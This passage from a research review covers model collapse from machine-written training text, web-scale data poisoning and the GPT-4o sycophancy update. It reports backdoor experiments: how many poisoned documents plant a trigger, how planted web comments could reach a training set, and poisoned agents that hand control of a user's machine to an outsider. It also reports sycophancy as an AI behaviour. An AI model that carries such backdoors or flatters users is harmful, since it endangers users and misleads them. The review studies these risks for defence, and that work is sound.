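Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by almost half on a typical token. It is fairer to compare the two models at similar loss, which they reach with medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean one (2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no better on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The case for the 4chan model is stronger with weak steering,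 which left the two models with nearly equal loss (2.65 and 2.63) and the 4chan model with less than half the clean model's ToxiGen score (16.3 against 36.3).

Commercial developers rely heavily on the methods in the last two rows. Ordinary fine-tuning gained only about two points from the 4chan text, while training on answer pairs gained more than eleven. Under strong steering, prompts designed to break the models' safeguards succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. The difference is 15 prompts out of 200 and could be chance.

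Releasing such a model's weights adds a risk, since other people could run it without the steering. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10% as a general rule. They found that figure for one small model and one forum, and advise developers to find their own by experiment.

### Other evidence on harmful text

Nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment on a much larger model. Other work on models of similar size suggests that harmful text is most useful when something marks it as harmful. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a model with 1.7 billion weights was easier to attack after fine-tuning if it had been pretrained on only the safest web pages. They cut successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4% by rewriting harmful pages to explain the harm, adding examples of refusals and tagging unsafe passages.

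Timing may also matter. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took copies of one partly trained model and finished their pretraining on different text. One copy finished on harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers, and another on ordinary web text. After identical fine-tuning, the first copy refused harmful requests no more often than the second. Further training on pairs of answers then lowered refusals by 24 percentage points in the first copy and 32 in the second. The same material did not reduce this drop when it was used earlier.

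Removing harmful text can also remove useful knowledge. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used an artificial medical world and deleted every statement about which drug would cause a given injury. Small models could still work out many answers from ordinary descriptions of side effects, and one type of attack succeeded 31% of the time. Deleting those descriptions too brought successful attacks close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) points out that filtering seems to work better against dangerous scientific knowledge than against toxicity.

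Other results give less support for leaving bad data in. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), pretraining text about AI systems affected how the trained models behaved, and identical post-training did not erase the difference. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), filtering unsafe pictures out of the training data for image generators made their output safer without any systematic loss of quality, although later fine-tuning on safe pictures undid part of the gain.

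## Training on text written by other models

The web pages in Mohri and colleagues' experiments predate 2023, so people wrote almost all of them. Chatbots have since written or revised a growing share of the web, and developers who crawl it now train new models partly on the output of old ones. Some researchers fear this will lead to model collapse, in which successive models trained on earlier models' output lose accuracy or variety. How serious the threat looks depends a lot on which losses count as collapse and on what happens to the older text.

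### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest case of collapse needs no language model. Suppose that people's heights follow a bell curve with variance σ². A program measures n people picked at random and fits a bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average x̄, and the fitted variance is

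[(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²] / n

The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because the program calculates the sample mean x̄ from the same n people, so x̄ lies closer to them than the true mean does. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n) × σ², where σ² is the true variance.

Now the program draws n invented heights from its fitted curve, throws the real ones away and fits a new curve. After t rounds, the expected variance is

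(1 − 1/n)ᵗ × σ²

With 100 people per round, each round removes 1% of the variance on average, and about 37% remains after 100 rounds. A few runs that keep much more variance raise that average, and a typical run ends with about 13%. Larger samples slow the loss in proportion, so with a million people per round, it takes a million rounds to get down to 37%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate correct on average, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero eventually. Random gains and losses don't cancel out when they multiply. For example, a variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends up at three quarters of its starting value. The fitted mean also drifts, because each new sample's average differs slightly from the previous mean.

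### Why rare cases go first

At the start, about one person in 370 has a height more than three standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, heights that extreme appear about once in 1.4 million draws, even if the mean hasn't moved. Meanwhile, the share of heights within one original standard deviation of the mean has grown from 68% to 90%, so anyone checking ordinary cases would think the program was doing well.

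Facts can drop out in the same way. If a fact appears in a share q of documents, and the next training set consists of M documents drawn at random, the chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − q)ᴹ. This is about 37% for a fact expected to appear once in the new set, and about 1 in 22,000 for one expected to appear ten times. A model that only copied frequencies could never recover a lost fact.

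Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. They point out that rare cases often concern marginalised groups, so average accuracy can stay high while the model gets much worse for some users. Real models also make other errors, because they may be too small to represent the data or because training doesn't find the best weights.

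### The experiment in *Nature*

The worry became widely known through a language model experiment that Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then used the model to generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations.

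Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without any original text, their perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

In another run, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and the team found only minor degradation. This run used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained articles may not be the only reason the degradation was minor.

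The models in the harsher run got worse, but even the later ones predicted Wikipedia better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so discards unusual ones before the next model trains. To check whether repeated phrases were causing the decline, the team penalised them, and the models did even worse.

Schaeffer, in *Comments on Shumailov et al*, objects that both runs threw away most of the previous data and kept the training set the same size. Developers keep most of their earlier data and enlarge the training set. The training sets for Meta's Llama models, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion.

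### Adding new text instead of replacing the old

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when machine-written data piles up alongside the original. Their mathematical analysis uses a linear model, which predicts a number from d inputs after training on T examples with noise of variance σ². The first model's expected error is

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

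Each later generation contributes T new examples, which the latest model has labelled with fresh noise. The error at generation n depends on what happens to the older examples:

| Training data at generation n | Error | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest T examples | E₁ × n | 100 × E₁ |
| n × T examples, all from the newest model | E₁ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) | 5.2 × E₁ |
| All examples so far, including the originals | E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) | 1.63 × E₁ |

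The sum in the last row never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. The noise added at generation i affects only one part in i of the data, and squaring the error turns 1/i into 1/i². Those terms shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) similarly concluded that, for bell curves, collapse occurs unless the data is kept or grows fast enough.

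Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pretrained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. These are their losses on held-out stories:

| Model size (weights) | Generation 1 | Generation 4, stories added | Generation 4, stories replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| 9 million, less random sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
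| 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Replacing the stories made every model worse, and far worse when the models mostly chose the most likely words. Adding stories lowered the loss slightly, probably because those models trained for longer on a larger set. The size of the set alone doesn't explain the difference between replacing and adding stories, because a 9-million-weight model trained on an equally large set written entirely by its predecessor had a loss of 2.18.

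This is good evidence that keeping old text prevents the damage from growing without limit, but weaker evidence that it preserves variety, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories in deliberately simple English, with little unusual material to lose. When the team repeated the experiment with a model that generates faces, error rose slowly even though they kept the original photographs. Glasses and accessories largely disappeared from the generated faces, although the model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them.

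### Whether 1% is enough

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, that collapse can follow when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic. They also studied a linear model. With n training examples in total, many more than the number of inputs d, its error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here p is the synthetic share of the data, and c² is the average squared gap between the synthetic source's answers and the true ones. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error cannot fall below p²c². The team calls this strong collapse, meaning that beyond some point a larger training set no longer helps.

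The formula makes the 1% claim look less alarming. With p = 0.01, the floor is one ten-thousandth of c², which would matter only for a model with almost no other error. If a quarter of the data is synthetic, the floor rises to one sixteenth of c², which could matter a great deal. The floor also depends on the quality of the synthetic text, because a source that is nearly always right has a tiny c².

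The theorem also doesn't depend on who wrote the data. Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data whose distribution differs from that of their test data, so human writing with a consistent error would create the same floor. This is close to Mohri and colleagues' point that more capacity can't correct for false pages that look just like true ones. If a developer can tell the two sources apart, the formula implies that the synthetic data should get almost no weight once real data is plentiful.

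The team's language experiment is less decisive than the theorem. Small GPT-2 models improved more slowly with additional training when some of the training stories were synthetic. The team expects the models to stop improving eventually but did not observe this. Here too, another language model had written the "original" stories.

The results from the two groups are compatible. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' linear model, the error after 100 generations is only 1.63 times the first model's. But training on 100 times as much real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of the first model's. Adding machine-written examples avoided a large rise in error but gained almost none of the benefit of a bigger training set.

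### Eight meanings of collapse

Much of the argument has been about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern rising error, which may mean any increase, a catastrophic increase or growth without limit. Four concern changes in the output, namely shrinking variety, lost rare cases, blurred categories and invented content. The last is a change in how much additional data helps.

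The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. In an earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that runaway error is unlikely as long as developers keep their old data and improve their filters. Schaeffer also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so this conclusion comes from one side of the dispute. Even so, they expect models to lose some rare material, which is the harm that matters most to people with unusual questions, though they can't say how much or how quickly.

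Rare facts can vanish long before a model collapses completely. In a model that only copies frequencies, the number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, a measure of its variety. With a web-sized collection, developers could train trillions of successive models before reaching that point. But a fact expected to appear once in the next training set has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, however large the set is.

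### Many models sharing one web

Most of these experiments follow one line of models, each learning from its predecessor. On the web, models learn from text written by many other developers' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means the second learns from the first. In the paper, a model collapses if its error becomes unboundedly larger than it would be with the same amount of real data.

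In their result, a model doesn't collapse if every source it learns from can be traced back to something stable, such as natural data or a model that no longer changes. This holds even if the model is trained entirely on synthetic text. But if three models learn only from one another, their errors build up without limit, and so do those of a fourth model that learns mostly from real data but takes a fixed share from one of the three.

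Models trained on web text all still learn from plenty of human writing, so on this account their errors should not grow without limit. But the theorem covers an endless series of training rounds, and models could still suffer a good deal of damage without contradicting it.

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, treats contamination as a disease that passes between models and collections of text. It persists if

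R₀ = √[(b₁ × b₂) / (r₁ × r₂)]

is greater than 1. Here b₁ is the rate at which models contaminate text, b₂ is the rate at which text contaminates models, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which contaminated text and models disappear through cleaning or age. Wang's three scenarios give values from 1.10 to 6.63. They rest on rough guesses, including one that about 12% of platforms try to remove machine text, so they are illustrations and not measurements.

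In Wang's experiments with GPT-2, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.68 to 0.38 along chains of models trained on one another's output. Drawing the synthetic text from five models instead of one lowered perplexity by about 2 points when all the training text was synthetic, but made no difference when half of it was. Having many AI companies is therefore unlikely to offer much protection if they all add to the same pool of text.

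### How much of the web is machine-written

The most thorough estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl releases between 2019 and August 2026 and ran them through software that detects machine-written text. Such software can flag human text and miss AI text, so they estimated its error rates from texts of known origin and from crawls older than 2022, then corrected for them. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

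*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, estimated that only 10% of English pages in July 2026 had substantial AI involvement. This is the share of pages that one detector flagged, uncorrected for the detector's errors. The higher estimate also includes AI-edited text. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but they may not explain all of it, since Visokay and colleagues used the same detector and found more machine text in English than in other languages.

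Estimates for new pages are higher and agree better:

| What was counted | Machine-written or AI-assisted share |
|---|---|
| All pages, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | 24% |
| All English pages, July 2026 (Bestvater and colleagues) | 10% |
| English pages published since ChatGPT's release, July 2026 (Bestvater and colleagues) | 35% |
| Newly published English websites, mid-2025 (Dolezal and colleagues) | 35% |

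The last figure comes from Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, who sampled sites from the Internet Archive, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. A developer who pretrains on a whole crawl gets the lower shares of AI text because most pages are old, but one who updates a model on recent pages gets closer to a third before any filtering.

Machine text is also unevenly spread across sites, so a developer's exposure to it depends heavily on which sites it chooses. Visokay and colleagues found machine text on 11.6% of pages from the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% of pages from the least linked, which include small businesses and personal sites. Bestvater and colleagues found it on about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, cites earlier estimates of roughly 40% for articles on Medium and Quora, over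 5% for new English Wikipedia articles and about 2.5% for Reddit posts up to mid-2024.

### Evidence from released models

If Visokay and colleagues are right, about 11% of web pages contained machine-written text when Olmo 3's crawls ended, and roughly a fifth did by May 2026, the date of the latest crawled pages in GPT-6 Astra's training data. Nobody appears to have shown that any released model has collapsed. Newer models have kept outperforming older ones on standard tests, so catastrophic collapse has not happened.

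Those tests provide little evidence about rare facts or variety. Post-training can also make a model give everyone similar answers, so that similarity doesn't prove collapse. To separate the causes, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on a crawl with machine-written text and one on a crawl without it, then compare their knowledge of obscure subjects and the variety of their answers to the same request.

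Bestvater and colleagues found that words typical of chatbots, such as "delve" and "tapestry", became more than twice as common between 2023 and 2026 on pages published since ChatGPT's release. A model trained on those pages will learn earlier models' style as ordinary English.

### Synthetic text made on purpose

Developers also generate training text deliberately, as the Olmo team did for much of its later training. Unlike with chatbot text collected from the web, they know which model wrote it, choose how much to use and can discard bad examples. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, choosing the amount controls p, and discarding bad examples reduces c².

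Checking generated text matters most when the check adds information that the generating model did not supply. Running generated code shows whether it works, and comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution shows whether it is right. Generated text on the open web gets a weaker check. People tend to share the better outputs, but spammers post text regardless of its quality.

Checking text for correctness doesn't keep it varied, because a million correct explanations can all follow the same pattern. These checks can also miss traits that the text doesn't visibly show. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model with a preference for owls generated data that had nothing to do with owls. Another model picked up the preference from that data, even after the researchers had filtered it. This happened only when both models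 came from the same base model, as is common when a developer uses one of its models to train the next.

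## Poisoned documents hidden in a web-scale training set

In most of the experiments so far, the harm depended on the proportion of the training text that was bad. Llama's scores barely moved when a fifth of its tweets were junk, and in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, very little damage results when 1% of the data is synthetic. If deliberate poisoning worked the same way, few people could manage it. Meta trained one of its Llama models on 15 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 15 billion tokens, or more than 100,000 novels. Attackers would also have to write more every time developers enlarged their training sets.

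Researchers have since found that some kinds of poisoning need only a small number of documents, however large the training set is. An attacker would still have to get those documents into a real training set and make their effect last through post-training.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the gibberish experiment mentioned earlier. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power well, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained extra versions of the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran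 every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

To test for the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs. A rise of more than 50 means the text has visibly broken down. In models trained on 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor.

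The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The backdoor appeared quite suddenly during training. Anthropic's graphs show that the two largest models acquired it after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after roughly 150 to 250. With 250 poisoned documents in total, the smallest model also ended with a much weaker backdoor than the others, so 250 was probably close to the minimum needed to backdoor it.

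The team found the same pattern with other behaviours. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and continued its pretraining on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many of them the model had trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples were needed for the attack to work.

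### Why more clean text does not dilute the poison

Imagine a model that only copies frequencies. After a given phrase, the probability that it continues in the poisoned way is

k / (k + m)

where k is the number of poisoned documents containing the phrase and m is the number of clean ones. Nobody except the attacker uses the trigger, so m is zero and the probability is 1, whether the rest of the collection holds a billion tokens or a trillion. A claim about a well-known company is different, because many clean pages mention the company too. If 250 poisoned pages compete with 10,000 clean ones, the poisoned version gets a probability of 2.4%. With 20 times as many clean pages, it gets 0.12%.

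Real models need repeated exposure to learn, which is presumably why 100 documents were too few. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that this offsets the larger amount of clean text they are trained on. This can't be the whole explanation, because quadrupling the clean text also made little difference when model size stayed the same. The team also found that putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made each one less effective. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, but they didn't test this directly.

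Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a much simpler case exactly, that of a tiny classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. Let π be the poisoned share of one class, and α the strength of the trigger, meaning how far it moves an input from its normal position. For a given rate of success, a classifier with fixed features requires

α ∝ 1 / π^(1/2)

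while a classifier that learns its own features, as modern networks do, requires only

α ∝ 1 / π^(1/4)

An attacker who cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 100 would need a trigger ten times as strong in the first case, but only about three times as strong in the second. Accuracy on clean inputs changes roughly in proportion to π², so a small amount of poison barely affects it. Both formulas help explain why tiny poisoned shares can work, but because they still depend on the share, they don't explain why a fixed number of documents would be enough.

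Damage to a model's general quality does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. They found approximately

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. A simple argument predicts that a is 2. The poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and close to the best setting the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that are not whole numbers and that change with model size and training time. They attribute this to rare examples, which carry a lot of what a model learns from text. Whatever the exact exponent, a share as small as 0.00016% should do very little to a model's general quality.

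Ordinary users of Souly and colleagues' models would therefore notice nothing unless the model retrieved text containing the trigger. Anthropic gives the example of someone who places the trigger on particular websites so that a model produces gibberish whenever it looks them up. That would be a nuisance, but the user could see that something had gone wrong.

### Backdoors that take more examples

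The figure of 250 applies to one very simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 attempts to fine-tune a model with 4 billion weights to secretly issue commands to other software after a trigger. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, again predicted the outcome, but the number needed was several times higher than 250. Close to the threshold, success depended on the random settings at the start of the run.

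Clean examples can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small poisoned sets that sometimes failed to produce a backdoor. When they mixed the same poisoned examples with clean ones of the same type and format, the models learned the backdoor reliably. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, a model can't learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger, because it has no clean examples for contrast. A reviewer who judges training examples one at a time could therefore underestimate their combined effect.

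Both results come from fine-tuning, where poisoned examples make up a large part of a small dataset. Pretraining data always includes plenty of clean text.

### False medical claims

A falsehood in training data needs no trigger, so it can reach anyone who asks about the subject. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in which Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training set. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation led to 4.8% more harmful content. The misinformation came from 2,000 articles the team generated for five dollars.

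That is 0.001% of the tokens and about 2.4 times as much text as in the 250 gibberish documents. The effect was much smaller than the near-total breakdown that followed the gibberish trigger. This fits the frequency argument, because a large training set already contains a lot of accurate writing about vaccines.

Even a small increase in false medical statements may be a more serious harm than gibberish, because anyone can recognise gibberish but a patient may not recognise a false statement about a vaccine. Testing may not reveal the problem either. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work, the most popular public tests for medical models failed to detect the poisoned ones.

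### From a web comment to a training set

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data, but an outsider has to get it past the crawler and the filters. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this was possible for several well-known datasets. They examined ten popular datasets and found two ways to guarantee that planted material would be included, then proposed defences and supplied software patches. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but organised campaigns to influence models have begun since.

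One of their estimates was that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for an early Olmo model, so this route alone could have poisoned nearly 0.3% of it. Newer collections contain far more of everything else. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's web-scale collection, according to Graf and colleagues, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. (The earlier figure counts tokens and the later one counts documents, so the comparison is rough.)

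Graf and colleagues therefore looked at the rest of the web, where many sites let strangers post comments. Their estimate of the inclusion probability multiplies three numbers:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first is the share of pages with a comment section, measured on 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release. The second is the chance that a comment on such a page remains after the page is converted to plain text. The third is the chance that the page then passes the filters used for Olmo 3. About 29% of the pages passed the general rules, 40% of those passed the language filter, and 47% of the rest passed the quality filter. Planted comments did about as well as the real comments they replaced.

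If each attempt has a 0.13% chance of success, getting 250 poisoned pages into the final collection would take roughly 190,000 attempts. However, 97% of those attempts fail because the page has no comment section. Excluding those pages reduces the number to about 6,300. Graf and colleagues consider either volume feasible with automated posting.

The true figure could be much higher. The team simulated the comments instead of posting them, so sites and moderators had no chance to block automated accounts or delete comments. The team also started from pages that Common Crawl had already visited, but a planted comment has no effect unless the crawler returns to the page. Commercial developers use other crawlers and filters, which may be stricter or looser than those used for Olmo 3.

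Combining the 0.13% and 250 figures also mixes two different kinds of poisoned text. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of random words, while Graf and colleagues' comments averaged fewer than 40 words of readable English. A page full of gibberish is much more likely to fail a quality filter, but a page with one short comment carries far less poison. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would produce a backdoor.

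Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the false or slanted claims. So the gibberish poison, which needs the fewest documents, seems to be the easiest to remove. Readable claims are more likely to survive rewriting, but they compete with everything else written on the subject.

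Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting documents into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer, so they would gain little from knowing that 250 documents are enough. On this view, the finding helps defenders more, since they can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a text.

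### What survives post-training

Souly and colleagues tested their pretrained models without any realistic post-training. Graf and colleagues did fine-tune theirs, and most of the planted preference for one company over its rival disappeared. The table shows how much more often their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the favoured company than a clean model did, in percentage points:

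| Poisoned share of tokens | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Cutting the dose of poisoned data a hundredfold reduced the effect by less than half before fine-tuning, and the dose made no consistent difference afterwards. Each pair of companies had only 20 test comparisons, so a remaining shift of two or three points could be chance. Comments written as plain prose, which would be the hardest to filter out, had no lasting effect at this size.

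Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had reached a less comforting result. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. They tried four kinds of poison:

| Intended effect | Needs a trigger | Lasted through post-training |
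|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating private instructions from its input | Yes | Yes, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Yes |

The gibberish backdoor lasted even when only 0.001% of the training data, about a million tokens, was poisoned. The false facts in the last row included the claim that California is larger than Texas. Post-training did not remove errors of this kind, which would affect anyone who asked the relevant question.

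The third attack was the most dangerous of the four, so its failure is somewhat reassuring. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had found safety training ineffective against backdoors, but had inserted those backdoors by fine-tuning rather than through pretraining data. The trigger still affected Zhang and colleagues' models, which often produced incoherent text instead of answering. The team suspects that the models were too weak to learn the intended behaviour. If so, more capable models might learn it.

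It isn't clear why slanted preferences survived in Zhang and colleagues' models but mostly faded in Graf and colleagues'. The dose doesn't explain it, because Zhang and colleagues spread their 0.1% over 100 comparisons, while Graf and colleagues used the same share for a single pair of companies. The post-training data differed, and Graf and colleagues used part of the Olmo team's more recent collection. But neither team varied the post-training to see whether it was responsible.

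### Agents that run commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then turned the models into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. This post-training used only clean data and included fine-tuning, training on pairs of answers and reinforcement learning. The poison was meant to make the finished agent run a command that would give an outsider control of the machine.

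One version of the backdoor responded to text that could plausibly occur in a user's own request, and another to a rare string that someone would have to plant. The table shows how often the more effective of two poison designs worked, both on a single try and at least once in 32 tries:

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary trigger, one try | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try | Rare trigger, 32 tries |
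|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The best-known figure, 92.7%, is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts went wrong. That is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger. For one user making one request, the relevant figure is 50.9%, which is still high. Both figures are averages over three training runs, which varied widely. For the middle-sized model with the ordinary trigger, the success rate within 32 attempts ranged from 24% to 84%.

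The poisoned agents almost never ran the command without a trigger, and they scored as well as clean agents on tests of general ability. The backdoor was weaker in almost every case before post-training, because the models had not yet learned to act as agents and so were less able to run the command.

The attack weakened sharply at lower doses. Hu and colleagues tried 250 poisoned documents at all three model sizes and found no effect. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-weight model responded to the rare trigger on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries. With 50,000 documents, success was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. If the number of documents alone determined success, those three figures should be similar. But each comes from a single run, and results varied so much between runs that the figures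 may mean little. So far, nobody has shown that a constant number of documents is enough for behaviour as complex as this.

### Larger models

Larger models kept more of the poisoned behavior in Hu and colleagues' experiment but less of it in Graf and colleagues'. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning data touches on what companies do and how to compare them, so it can correct a slanted preference. It contains nothing about a secret trigger, so it doesn't train the model to unlearn the response. Larger models may be better both at learning what the fine-tuning data covers and at retaining what it doesn't.

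Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, however. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor faded slowly during further pretraining on clean text, at a rate that varied with how they had inserted it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of a simple backdoor from 100% to 40% in an agent with 7 billion weights. But that backdoor, too, was inserted after pretraining.

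There is little evidence from models close to the size of commercial ones. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 72 billion weights picked up hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. The largest models pretrained on deliberately poisoned text appear to be Souly and colleagues', which have 13 billion weights and were trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth of the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama. Among models that were poisoned in pretraining and then went through full post-training, the largest are Zhang and colleagues', with 7 billion weights.

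Developers could settle much of this themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless backdoors to their own large training runs at several doses, then check which remain in the finished model.

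## User ratings and conversations that change a model for everyone

Chatbot users send their words directly to the developer, whereas someone who plants a document on the web depends on a crawler finding it and filters keeping it. Users' chats don't immediately change the model for other people, but many developers later train on them and on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People have worried about users spoiling a chatbot for others since at least 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within about a day because users had got it to post racist abuse. The best-documented recent case did not involve malice.

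### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and praised them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

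The change came from post-training. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the training software scores them, and the model's weights shift towards the answers with higher scores. Each score combines several reward signals, for example whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In its simplest form, the combination is a weighted sum:

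total reward = w₁ × main signal + w₂ × user ratings

For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

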